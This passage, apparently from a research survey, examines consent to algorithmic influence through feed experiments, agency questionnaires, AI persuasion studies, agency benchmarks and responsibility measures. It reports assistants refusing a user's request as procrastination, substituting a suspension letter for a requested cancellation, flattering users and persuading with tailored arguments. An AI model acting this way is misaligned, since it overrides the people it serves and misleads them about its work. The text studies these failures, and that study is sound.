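$$\text{expected net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the net value would be negative, the forward-looking self doesn't open the app. Let *v* be 1.5 and *W* be 1, and compare three feeds:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Average length (videos) | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.2 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.6 | 6.50 | 1.00 |
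| Interesting for longer | 0.84 | 0.2 | 6.50 | 2.88 |

Making the feed more moreish and making it interesting for longer both lengthen the average visit by 24%, so a company that looks only at visit length can't tell which change it has made. The first change cuts the visit's value to the user by more than half, while the second makes the user better off.

If the company keeps increasing *p* and changes nothing else, the average visit grows to 7.5 videos when *p* reaches about 0.71. The visit's net value to the user is then zero, and any further increase makes the user quit altogether. More moreish videos may also be more enjoyable, in which case the user can gain at first and lose only later.

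The model assumes that the forward-looking self's preferences are the user's own, so it can't show that a plan made at nine o'clock is more truly the person's own than a wish to continue at half past ten. It also assumes that the forward-looking self foresees the extra videos and opens the app anyway. Such a user has arguably accepted the extra videos as part of a visit, although someone with the feed that is harder to stop watching would rather have the five videos they want without the one and a half they don't, and the feed doesn't offer that choice.

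### Paying people to stop and letting them set limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) let some people limit their own app use. In 2020, they had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. They separately randomized who could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override them immediately.

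Paying people to use the apps less cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who weren't paid in the three weeks after the payment ended, and 12 minutes less in the next three weeks. This is evidence of habit, since using the apps less for a while made people use them less later. The limits people set on their own use cut it by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to set limits.

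The payment shows that late-night scrollers could have stopped much earlier than they usually did. It gives a rough estimate of their unused resistance, although the money was also a new reason to stop. The limits are better evidence of what people wanted, and they reduced use much less. Someone who could easily have put the phone down an hour earlier may have wanted to stop only twenty minutes earlier.

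Participants also underestimated their future use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%, so they foresaw most of their scrolling. This gives some support to the model's assumption that users are forward-looking.

The best-known figure from the study is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Only 22 of those minutes come directly from the experiment. The rest come from an economic model in which each day's extra use strengthens the next day's habit, and they depend on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. The effect also varies widely between people. A policy brief with the same title, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% expressed no desire to change how much they used their phones.

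The data come from the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most platforms. They also include web browsers, where people do many things that involve no recommender. We therefore can't infer from the 48-minute figure how much of today's scrolling goes against people's plans.

### What users say about the posts they get

Setting a limit on an app shows that someone wants to use it less, but not which posts they object to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, asked about individual posts. In February 2023, they had 806 American users of Twitter (now X) install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw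 the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

People slightly preferred the tweets picked by Twitter's engagement ranking to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations overall. But they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent ones, and those tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. The ranking therefore increased time spent while showing people tweets they liked only slightly more overall, and political tweets they liked less.

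Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from tweets they had said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Tweets hostile to the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Stated preferences can therefore reflect the same partisan tastes that critics blame the ranking for exploiting. Nobody had told participants what reading such tweets regularly might do to their opinions, so their stated preferences were also not reflective endorsement.

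In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated their own news feeds. These feeds overlapped less with an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did. Participants also said they wanted politically diverse views, and curating their own feeds did not reduce their exposure to opposing political views. This differs from the Twitter result, perhaps because people consider balance when they put together a whole feed but not when they judge one tweet at a time. The preferences people state may therefore depend on whether researchers ask about a post or a feed.

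### Users who would prefer that nobody used it

Some people want to keep an app only because everyone else has it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with real incentives among college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The figures here come from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title. They asked 1,000 students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while others kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about deactivating everyone's accounts at once, including the student's own. Users were willing to pay an average of $28 for this to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram.

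The second answer shows that much of the $59 is compensation for being left out, so the first answer alone is not good evidence that students value TikTok highly. By the researchers' measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

This bears on whether use is voluntary, which depends partly on the alternatives. A student can leave TikTok at any time but can't choose a campus where nobody talks about it. Still, the pressure in this study comes from other students, and the prices cover whole platforms, including messages from friends. A student may wish TikTok had never existed and still be happy with the next video it recommends. The study is evidence against treating membership as approval, but it provides little evidence about whether members accept the recommender's influence.

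### What newer feed experiments add

Larger experiments from 2025 and 2026 change the feed to separate the recommender's influence from the user's. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts for two million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, while another six million kept the usual feed. Over a month, the random feed cut time on the platform by 35%, a measure of how much personalisation helps keep people there. It also cut the number of toxic posts (abusive political posts about India's Muslim minority) that people saw by 27%.

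People with the random feed shared fewer toxic posts, but their chance of sharing a toxic post they had seen rose by 18%. The most affected users reported moving to other apps. Kalra concludes that people have fixed tastes and seek out matching posts when the algorithm stops supplying them. This challenges the view that feeds create the demand they serve. But the participants had used the personalised feed before the experiment began, so it may have shaped their tastes. A month without it can show that those tastes are hard to undo, but not whether the feed created them.

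The two million users had agreed to the experiment only by accepting the platform's terms of service. Kalra counts this as an advantage, because studies that ask people to sign up attract unusual participants. But such permission means little as consent, since few users can have had a random feed in mind when they gave it.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X in summer 2023 to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching the algorithm off had no significant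 effect on engagement or on these views.

The difference may lie partly in whom people follow. Those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. In a smaller group with suitable data, the researchers examined what people's chronological feeds would contain after the experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for people who had been switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may also have been different to begin with and reacted more strongly to new content.

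The recommender had influenced which accounts people followed here, so even a follow, which is more explicit than a few extra seconds of viewing, is uncertain evidence of consent. Some people may have been glad to discover those accounts, but anyone who later turned off the algorithm would still get posts from accounts it had led them to follow, so opting out would not undo its earlier influence.

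The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month experiment during the 2024 US presidential election. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on three platforms, and compared five new rankings with the usual feeds. The main result was lower polarisation with no loss of engagement. When two feeds hold attention equally well but affect people's attitudes differently, engagement can't show which effect users would accept.

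### Whether controls measure consent

If users can adjust or switch off a recommender but don't, a company may take this as evidence of consent. The strength of this evidence depends on whether users know about the controls and whether the controls work.

Use of feed and screen-time controls varies widely with how a platform presents them. Before the experiment on X, 76% of participants were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Most large platforms and phones include tools for limiting screen time, but Allcott and colleagues write that people rarely use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. In their own experiment, where participants were guided through setting limits during surveys, 89% set them, and 78% kept binding ones until the final weeks.

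At most 58% of participants had said they wanted to change their phone use at all, so the experiment doesn't show that nearly everyone wants limits and is held back only by bad menus. If the group that could set limits was typical, at least 31% of it set one without having expressed a wish to change. Some of them may have been content with their phone use overall but wanted to use one app less. Others probably set a limit because a survey had just suggested it. Guidance can uncover a wish, but it also steers people, so neither the low figure from the menus nor the high figure from the experiment is a neutral measure of what people want.

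Controls also differ in how well they work. The time limits did reduce use. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers built feeds from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline feed 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. For other participants, who configured a feed by hand, the result was close to a tie, 33% to 28%. Different participants tested each method, so this is only suggestive evidence that interviews work better. The near tie does show that someone can use every available setting and still not get a feed they like better, in which case their continued use of it would be poor evidence that it suits them.

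Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, interviewed 19 people about the recommenders they used. Twelve felt they had little control, and few had explored the settings. Three didn't expect the settings to help, two had trouble finding them, and one didn't know they existed. Some kept seeing content they had dismissed. Nine tried to train the system through their behaviour, for example by deliberately engaging with certain posts, and four avoided interacting so they wouldn't leave traces.

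For nearly half of these people, some of the logged behaviour was meant as a message to the recommender. A "like" from someone who is trying to train a feed may be a request for more posts of that kind rather than a sign of enjoyment. People who avoid interacting may look indifferent to posts they care about. The sample is small and consists mostly of students and people in technology or design, so it can't show how common these habits are. But it does show several reasons for leaving the settings alone other than contentment, so a company can't treat unused settings as permission.

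Wu and colleagues also showed participants a mock-up of an app with many more controls, such as sliders for weighting each type of data. Ratings of perceived control rose from 2.77 to 4.51 out of 5. These ratings reflect participants' impressions of the interface, since they had not used the controls on a working feed. Some said that knowing the controls existed would increase their trust even if they never used them. A company could therefore gain trust by adding settings that change very little.

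Five of the 19 said that users shouldn't be solely responsible for knowing what they can control. They wanted designers and regulators to take the initiative, and one compared platforms and policymakers to adults who guide children. That comparison goes too far for anyone who wants adults' choices to count, because a child's agreement usually doesn't authorise much. But users do need help, because they can't use a control they have never heard of, and only the company can put it where they will see it.

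### Limits, prices and continued scrolling

The argument for revealed preference is that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their statements, because scrolling takes time they could have spent otherwise. People tell researchers that they want serious news and opposing views, perhaps because it sounds good, and then watch something else. Kalra's users left when the feed stopped matching their tastes, and even in the Twitter study people slightly preferred what the engagement ranking chose. A company that overrode these choices would be replacing users' judgment about how to spend their time with its own.

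Kleinberg and colleagues reply with an example. A party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. The amount eaten is the same in each case, so the host needs to know more about the food or the guest. The example doesn't show that videos are like crisps, and for many users they may be more like salad.

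The limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues make this reply harder to dismiss, because setting a limit is also a choice. Someone who sets a limit at nine and would break it at half past ten has revealed two conflicting preferences. A defender of revealed preference can't settle the conflict by saying that actions count more than words, since setting the limit and breaking it are both actions. They need a reason to give priority to the later one.

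A time limit that users set for themselves has two advantages over continued scrolling as evidence of consent. They set it before the feed has had its effect that evening, and it is a deliberate act with a definite scope, such as thirty minutes of Instagram. But the limit isn't always the better guide. People set strict limits when they feel guilty, and an evening may turn out better than they expected.

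Willingness to pay also measures how much people care. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the limit tool. The tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or about 7.7 hours over that time, so they valued each hour prevented at roughly 55 cents. That is a modest sum, but people don't usually pay to be kept from something they wholly accept. A separate group of students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks. The two prices are consistent because a person can want an app and also want less of it. The $4.20 is better evidence about the extra half hour, because the $59 combines the value of the videos, the friends and the fear of missing out.

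A limit tool that makes people wait before extending their limit could help distinguish a changed plan from a passing temptation. In the original experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. Allcott and colleagues are using these differences to study how much flexibility such tools should allow. If many people extend a limit when they can do so immediately but few do after a two-minute wait, most of the immediate extensions were probably impulsive. The test isn't perfect, because waiting is a nuisance and someone who really wants another video can open a different app. Still, someone who waits twenty minutes and then keeps watching gives much better evidence of wanting to watch than someone who never stopped.

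## Questionnaires and automated tests of user agency

Users can set or extend a time limit on only a few kinds of influence, so researchers also ask people how much control they felt they had, or test whether an assistant behaves in ways that leave users in control.

### What agency scales ask

Agency is a person's capacity to direct their own choices and actions. Some questionnaires measure how much control people feel they have. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), for example, uses a 13-item scale on which people rate their sense of agency over a powered wheelchair's movements from 1 to 7. Passengers notice at once if the wheelchair turns right when they meant to go left, but people whose opinion an assistant has shifted have no such cue, because the new opinion feels like their own.

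*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) suggests asking whether users feel they can direct a conversation with an AI agent and change the agent's settings. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) adds the freedom to disagree, and proposes recording how much control the user reports, whether the agent offers alternatives, and whether it accepts a refusal.

Other questions are about whether a decision was the user's own. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants rated whether their choice was "based on my own judgment rather than on the agent's influence". This wording treats judgement and influence as opposites, but a person can use their own judgement to accept a good argument from the agent. The answer scale in the published questionnaire also runs from "very ineffective" to "very effective", which doesn't fit the statement. If participants saw those labels,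 their ratings are hard to interpret.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) lists the usual steps for building a sound questionnaire: writing the questions carefully, having experts review them, getting feedback from likely respondents, and testing the result statistically. One common statistic measures whether people answer related questions consistently. A high value doesn't show that the questions measure agency, because people who like an assistant might rate it highly on everything.

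A scale meant to inform judgements about consent also needs to be checked against influence that researchers have measured independently. Scores should change when an experiment makes an assistant more influential, but not when it only makes the assistant more pleasant. A scale that passed would show only whether people can tell how much an assistant has influenced them, and people who can tell might still object to that influence.

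### Felt influence and measured influence

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, came close to running this check. They had 240 American investors rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. No ranking was objectively correct, and the researchers had assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to argue for. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, age and household. For a separately chosen half, it matched its writing style to their personality.

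The distance between two rankings is the total number of places by which the companies' positions differ:

$$F(x,y) = \sum_{s} \left| \text{position of } s \text{ in } x - \text{position of } s \text{ in } y \right|$$

If the chatbot argues for ranking three companies A, B, C and a participant starts with B, A, C, two companies are each one place off, so the distance between the rankings is 2. If the participant then adopts the chatbot's ranking, they have moved 2 places towards it. The greatest possible distance is 4.

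When the chatbot tailored its arguments to people's circumstances, 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking (odds ratio 2.04), and multiplied the odds of a larger change in any direction by 2.48 or 2.53, depending on how the researchers measured the size of the change. The chatbot relied on the same evidence in both cases.

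The researchers detected no difference in participants' seven ratings of the chatbot, which covered the quality of its replies, the correctness of its ranking, its intelligence, its likeability, two kinds of trust and participants' willingness to return. For six of these ratings, the data are inconsistent with a difference larger than 0.4 standard deviations, but the result for likeability is less certain. A company that monitored only such ratings would have missed a large change in its product's influence.

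But participants did notice that they had been influenced. Their average rating of how much the chatbot had influenced them rose from 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7. Matching the chatbot's style to their personality, which had no reliable effect on rankings, left this rating almost unchanged. The questions about felt influence therefore worked roughly as a valid scale should. None of them covered whether people felt free to disagree. Answers to such a question would have been hard to interpret, because the chatbot was instructed to remind people periodically that the decision was theirs, which could make them feel freer without reducing its influence.

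The amount of influence a study finds also depends on the measure it uses. Besides ranking the companies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each. On average, these ratings moved 27.6 points in the chatbot's favour with tailored arguments and 27.4 without. Tailoring changed how people ranked the companies but apparently not how likely they said they were to invest.

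#### Role-play training

Fan and colleagues tried to make people harder to persuade. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, some of their 274 American participants acted as a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing the replies that would earn a reward. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money for no stated cause, or recommended hotels while featuring a particular one. No real money changed hands.

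The chatbot persuaded 59.4% of those who had watched the video and 48.2% of those who had done the role-play. After adjustment for people's backgrounds, the odds ratio for role-play relative to video was 0.58. People who rated their decision as more their own were less likely to have been persuaded.

This link is weak evidence that a sense of autonomy protects people, because they rated their autonomy after deciding. Someone who has just refused to hand over money has an obvious reason to say the decision was their own. The training raised the average rating only from 5.58 to 5.79 out of 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

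Other answers in the same study were no better as measures of influence. Before using the chatbot, trained and untrained participants were about equally confident that they could prevent AI from influencing their everyday decisions (5.50 and 5.37), but the trained group was then harder to persuade. Trained participants also found the hotel chatbot more persuasive than untrained participants did, yet fewer of them chose the hotel it featured.

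#### Why the two results need not conflict

In the investment study, people's ratings of the chatbot's effect on their own decision followed its measured influence, as people's sense of autonomy seemed to in the role-play study. The ratings that stayed flat in the investment study were about the chatbot itself, such as whether it was intelligent. The two studies therefore largely agree, since an investor can consistently think that an adviser is no better than average and that it changed their mind.

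The studies also compare different things. Rahman and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups, so tailoring caused the difference in rankings. The link between autonomy and refusal comes from comparing people who made different decisions. A questionnaire can distinguish people who refused from people who agreed without being sensitive enough to detect a change in the system. In the role-play study, the share of people persuaded fell by 11 percentage points, but the autonomy rating barely changed.

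People whose views changed a lot but who felt that nobody had influenced them are of most interest in studying consent. To find them, researchers would have to compare how much influence each person reported with how much that person's views changed.

### Scoring the assistant with simulated users

Questionnaires are slow, and developers want to test a model before anyone uses it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) automated tests for six kinds of model behaviour that they expect to support human agency. For each behaviour, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users and scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, grouped similar messages and chose one from each group, which left 500 varied tests.

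Another model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault, down to a minimum of zero. In one test, a statistics student asks for help in working out why a measure of fit keeps falling, without being told the answer. A reply loses 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for a method that leaves the student nothing to work out, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. The average scores of 25 models were low:

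| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with money or other ordinary benefits | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
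| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest, at 25.1%, for respecting users' unusual values. They averaged 59.5% for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8% for xAI's models.

To check the automatic grader, o3, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. o3 was therefore closer to the average human judgment than most individual people were, but people disagree a good deal about which replies support agency.

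#### A larger successor

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combined criteria from 26 benchmarks, including the one by Sturgeon and colleagues, and replaced single messages with conversations of up to six turns. Claude Opus 5 drafted 809 criteria, experts reviewed them, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six scenarios for each criterion. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour in question had occurred. Testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

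The ten models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for desired behaviours and avoided the undesired behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for undesired ones. On criteria about agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. On the criteria about assistants that impose their own judgement on a user's plans, all ten models showed every undesired behaviour in every conversation. Either all ten models have this fault, or the criteria count ordinary help as intrusion.

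Luna, the judge, was also one of the models tested, and it and its sibling GPT-5.6 Terra had the top scores on both overall measures. Those scores may be deserved, or Luna may favour replies like its own. When Luna judged the same conversations three times, all three verdicts agreed in 82.5% of cases. In a separate review by outside experts, the majority view matched Luna's verdict 83.3% of the time.

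#### Nobody there to consent

In one conversation, a simulated user is choosing between a stable job and an offer in another city. Terra sets out a way to compare them. When the user grows frustrated and demands a definite answer, Terra writes "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat this as a failure because the model made the choice for the user.

A real person who made that demand might have been delegating knowingly or might have been too tired to think, and whether they consented depends on which was true. There is no such fact about the simulated user, which was a program with no job or family to lose. Claude Sonnet 5 made the demand as a test, under instructions to elicit a failure and to keep trying when the assistant deflected.

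A better simulator might predict how often people give in, but it would not solve this problem, because predicting that someone would agree doesn't mean they have agreed. Current simulations may not even predict that rate well. Fan and colleagues cite a success rate of up to 57% in OpenAI's tests of one AI against another, in a scenario where a chatbot tries to extract money. In the same scenario, the chatbot succeeded with 11 of their own 34 untrained participants (32.4%), though this is a small sample.

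Automated tests can still measure whether an assistant gives users what they need in order to consent, such as the relevant trade-offs and an easy way to say no. They are less suitable when an assistant loses points for doing what the user asked, as in the test for important decisions. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users will prefer assistants with lower scores, and they warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

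### Whether the user can change course

Users who consent to ongoing influence must be able to withdraw that consent. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studies assistants that make withdrawal difficult because they remember too much. In what Yang calls relational schema lock-in, the assistant lets its picture of the user from earlier exchanges override the user's current request without permission. Sycophancy is a different problem, in which the assistant gives too much weight to what the user says at the moment.

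Yang first collected 118 public reports of related problems. In one report, a user asked for one last image prompt, and the assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. In some role-playing apps, when users tried to leave a relationship, the system wrote their character as staying. These are selected complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is. Yang then used controlled conversation histories to reproduce the conflict in six models. The models generally kept to positions from the earlier exchanges. Some openly resisted the new request, while others carried out a changed version of it.

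The last study tested the consequences on 360 people. Yang distinguishes task completion (whether the action went ahead) from faithful enactment (whether it carried out the user's current instruction). Open resistance by the assistant lowered completion, but the letters people sent were faithful. When the assistant instead substituted a letter suspending an arrangement for one cancelling it, people sent letters about as often as usual, and 75.0% sent the suspension. A company that counted only completed tasks would therefore have missed the substitution.

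Some of the 75.0% who sent the letter may have read it and decided that a suspension was better, so the assistant didn't necessarily override them all. The clearest cases of overriding are the 11 who sent it and still said they wanted to cancel. To separate persuasion from substitution, a researcher could have the assistant offer another group both letters, clearly labelled. If far fewer people then chose the suspension, most of those who sent the substituted letter had probably not accepted the change.

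Users can also authorise an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang excludes such cases from lock-in, so a late-night video block that the user asked for would not count. A fair test therefore has to check what the user authorised before scoring the assistant for resisting.

Most agency scales rely on the user's impression of whether they can change course, but a person may feel free to do so because they have never tried. This kind of test has them try, then checks what the assistant did to see whether they actually can. It works best for instructions, which produce something to inspect, such as a letter or a booking. It is less suited to beliefs, because a user can't cancel a change the assistant has already made to what they believe. If a user never uses an available way to withdraw, such as a feed setting, that doesn't show that they agree to being steered.

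### The proposal to test psychological competence

Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* that evaluators should ask how a conversation affects the user's capacity to think, feel and decide. They define psychological competence as an AI system's ability to support accurate reasoning, emotional stability and autonomous decisions in a way that suits the user and the situation. This is different from the user's own competence, which consent depends on.

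The proposal covers five domains: reading the context, responding to emotion, handling the social signals that create trust and authority, influencing behaviour, and adapting to people such as children who may be more easily swayed. In its example, a user describes a conflict with another person to two systems. The first confirms that the other person meant harm and recommends a confrontation. The second acknowledges the user's feelings, keeps several explanations open and leaves the decision with the user. The proposal is useful because it would distinguish these replies, which might both pass a test for harmful content.

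It is less useful as a single measure, because a skilled manipulator, like a good adviser, reads context well, responds to emotion and knows how to sound trustworthy. Only the behavioural influence domain clearly separates the two, so a manipulative system could get a high average over all five domains because of the abilities that make its manipulation effective. Evaluators studying consent would need to report that domain separately.

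The paper is conceptual and contains no data. For testing before release, it suggests prepared scenarios, expert ratings and AI judges. ImpactBench, which appeared three months later, uses all three and shares their main limitation. These methods assess the assistant's conduct and only estimate its effect on a person. Economides and colleagues acknowledge that validation requires evidence from real users. Several of them disclose that they run or advise organisations working on AI and behaviour. These ties don't discredit the argument, but they make independent validation more important.

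The most promising part of the proposal is to follow users over time with established psychological questionnaires to detect changes in their confidence, the quality of their decisions and their independence of thought. *ComBodied Agents* similarly recommends measuring whether help changes a person's later ability to understand and decide, and comparing this with what happens without help. For example, someone who has spent three months asking an assistant about a relationship could work through a new disagreement without it, and researchers could compare their reasoning with that of people who had never had the assistant. If high questionnaire scores for psychological competence didn't predict better results on a test like this, they would be weak evidence of users' agency.

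## Dividing responsibility between user and system

A test can show that an assistant leaves people less able to decide for themselves without showing who is responsible for what they then do. Suppose a user describes their partner's behavior and asks, "is this manipulation?" The assistant says yes to flatter them, and the user sends their partner an accusing message and loses the relationship. The user sent the message, the assistant told them it was manipulation, and a company trained the assistant. How to divide responsibility among them depends first on which kind of responsibility we mean.

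Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish four kinds of responsibility in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as a radiologist's duty to read each scan. Causal responsibility is how much a party's contribution changed the outcome. Legal responsibility, or liability, is what a court can make a party answer for. Moral responsibility is whether a party deserves blame or praise.

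The user and the assistant are both causally responsible for the accusing message, because it would not have been sent without both of them. The company has role responsibility for how its product gives advice. Moral blame depends partly on what each side knew. The company may have learned from its own tests that the assistant flatters people, while the user probably did not know this. A court might well hold nobody liable, because the law rarely compensates people for a broken relationship.

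A surgeon's cut has the same physical effect whether or not the patient consented to it, so consent doesn't change the surgeon's causal responsibility. But it greatly affects whether the surgeon deserves blame or owes damages. A measure of causal responsibility therefore can't show whether a user consented to a system's influence, although it can show how strong that influence was.

### Counting the changes that would have mattered

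An action is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. One measure of causal responsibility, which Douer and Meyer describe before proposing their own, gives each party a score of

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes to the situation that would make the party's action pivotal.

Suppose the user will leave their partner if either the chatbot or a close friend agrees with the suspicion, and both agree. The user would still have left without the chatbot's agreement, because the friend's was enough. The chatbot's agreement would have been pivotal if the friend had disagreed, which is one change, so *N* is 1 and the chatbot scores 1/2, as does the friend. The user's own decision to act on the agreement was pivotal without any changes, so *N* is 0 and the user scores 1.

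This measure gives the chatbot some responsibility for an influence that turned out to be unnecessary, while asking only what would have happened without the chatbot would give it none. But the calculation requires knowing what the user would have done if the friend had disagreed, and a chat log seldom contains that information. Douer and Meyer object that the measure is based on one known outcome and does not account for chance. A designer needs to know how much people will contribute on average over many future uses.

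### Measuring the human share with entropy

Their own measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If *Z* is the action that finally happens, its entropy is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* stand for all the automation's variables, meaning the information it gathers, its analysis and the action it selects. The human share of causal responsibility is then

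$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know what the automation did. The human share is 0 if the automation's output completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is statistically independent of the output.

For example, an assistant recommends a savings account half of the time and an investment fund the other half, and a user follows 90% of each kind of recommendation. The user ends up with each product half of the time, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation,

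$$H(Z \mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469.$$

If the user follows 90% of the recommendations, the human share of responsibility is about 0.47. If the user follows 99%, it falls to about 0.08. The share is so high in the first case because entropy measures how unpredictable the user's action is, and even occasional departures from the advice make the action much harder to predict.

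Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, with a human operator who decides whether to attack. They assume the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the system is. When the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator to the difference between targets and harmless ones, the operator's share of the responsibility drops below 20%, although the operator makes every final decision. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee the human any real influence.

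In another of their results, which matters more for steering, the operator's share is under 10% when the system is three times as sensitive as the operator and both weigh mistakes in the same way. If they weigh mistakes very differently, the share rises to between 40% and 50%, because a rational operator relies less on a system that has different priorities. A user who doesn't know that a chatbot has a hidden goal has no such reason to rely on it less.

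#### Why the human share is a poor guide to consent

The formula gives these shares to users who receive the two recommendations equally often:

| What the user does | Human share |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 |
| Follows 99% of them | 0.08 |
| Follows 90% of them | 0.47 |
| Ignores them and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

An experienced investor may compare the assistant's record with their own, decide that the assistant's is better and follow the assistant every time. This investor has come close to authorising the assistant's influence but scores 0, the same as someone who never thought of disagreeing. The formula counts only the influence people exert, so it leaves out resistance they could have offered but didn't. The person who tosses a coin scores 1 without using any judgement.

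A low share doesn't prove deference either. If the investor and the assistant separately reach the same conclusions from the same facts, the recommendation predicts the investor's choice perfectly, and the human share is 0 even if the investor never read it. This follows from the definition, because Douer and Meyer set out to measure the human's unique contribution. Experiments on advice have the same difficulty when a person's first answer agrees with the AI's.

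The formula also fails when the system pushes everyone the same way. Suppose a chatbot recommends a sponsored book to every customer. Because the recommendation never varies, knowing it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about who will buy. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) therefore equals *H*(*Z*), and the human share is 1 no matter how many sales the chatbot caused.

Adding customers who never used the chatbot helps only a little. Suppose we combine two equal groups from Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, one that used the promoting chatbot (61.2% chose a sponsored book) and one that used the search page (22.4%). If *Y* is the chatbot's presence, the human share is still 0.88, although the chatbot nearly tripled the rate of sponsored choices. Most of that 0.88 reflects differences between readers that the chatbot's presence doesn't predict, so it doesn't measure the readers' share of the responsibility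 for being steered.

The measure may be more useful for tracking one person over time. It assumes that behaviour is stable, but Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating it when people are still learning. If a user followed 90% of an assistant's advice in the first month and 99% in the sixth, their share of responsibility would fall from 0.47 to 0.08. That could be an early sign of dependence, or the user may have learned that the advice is good.

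### How ordinary people assign responsibility

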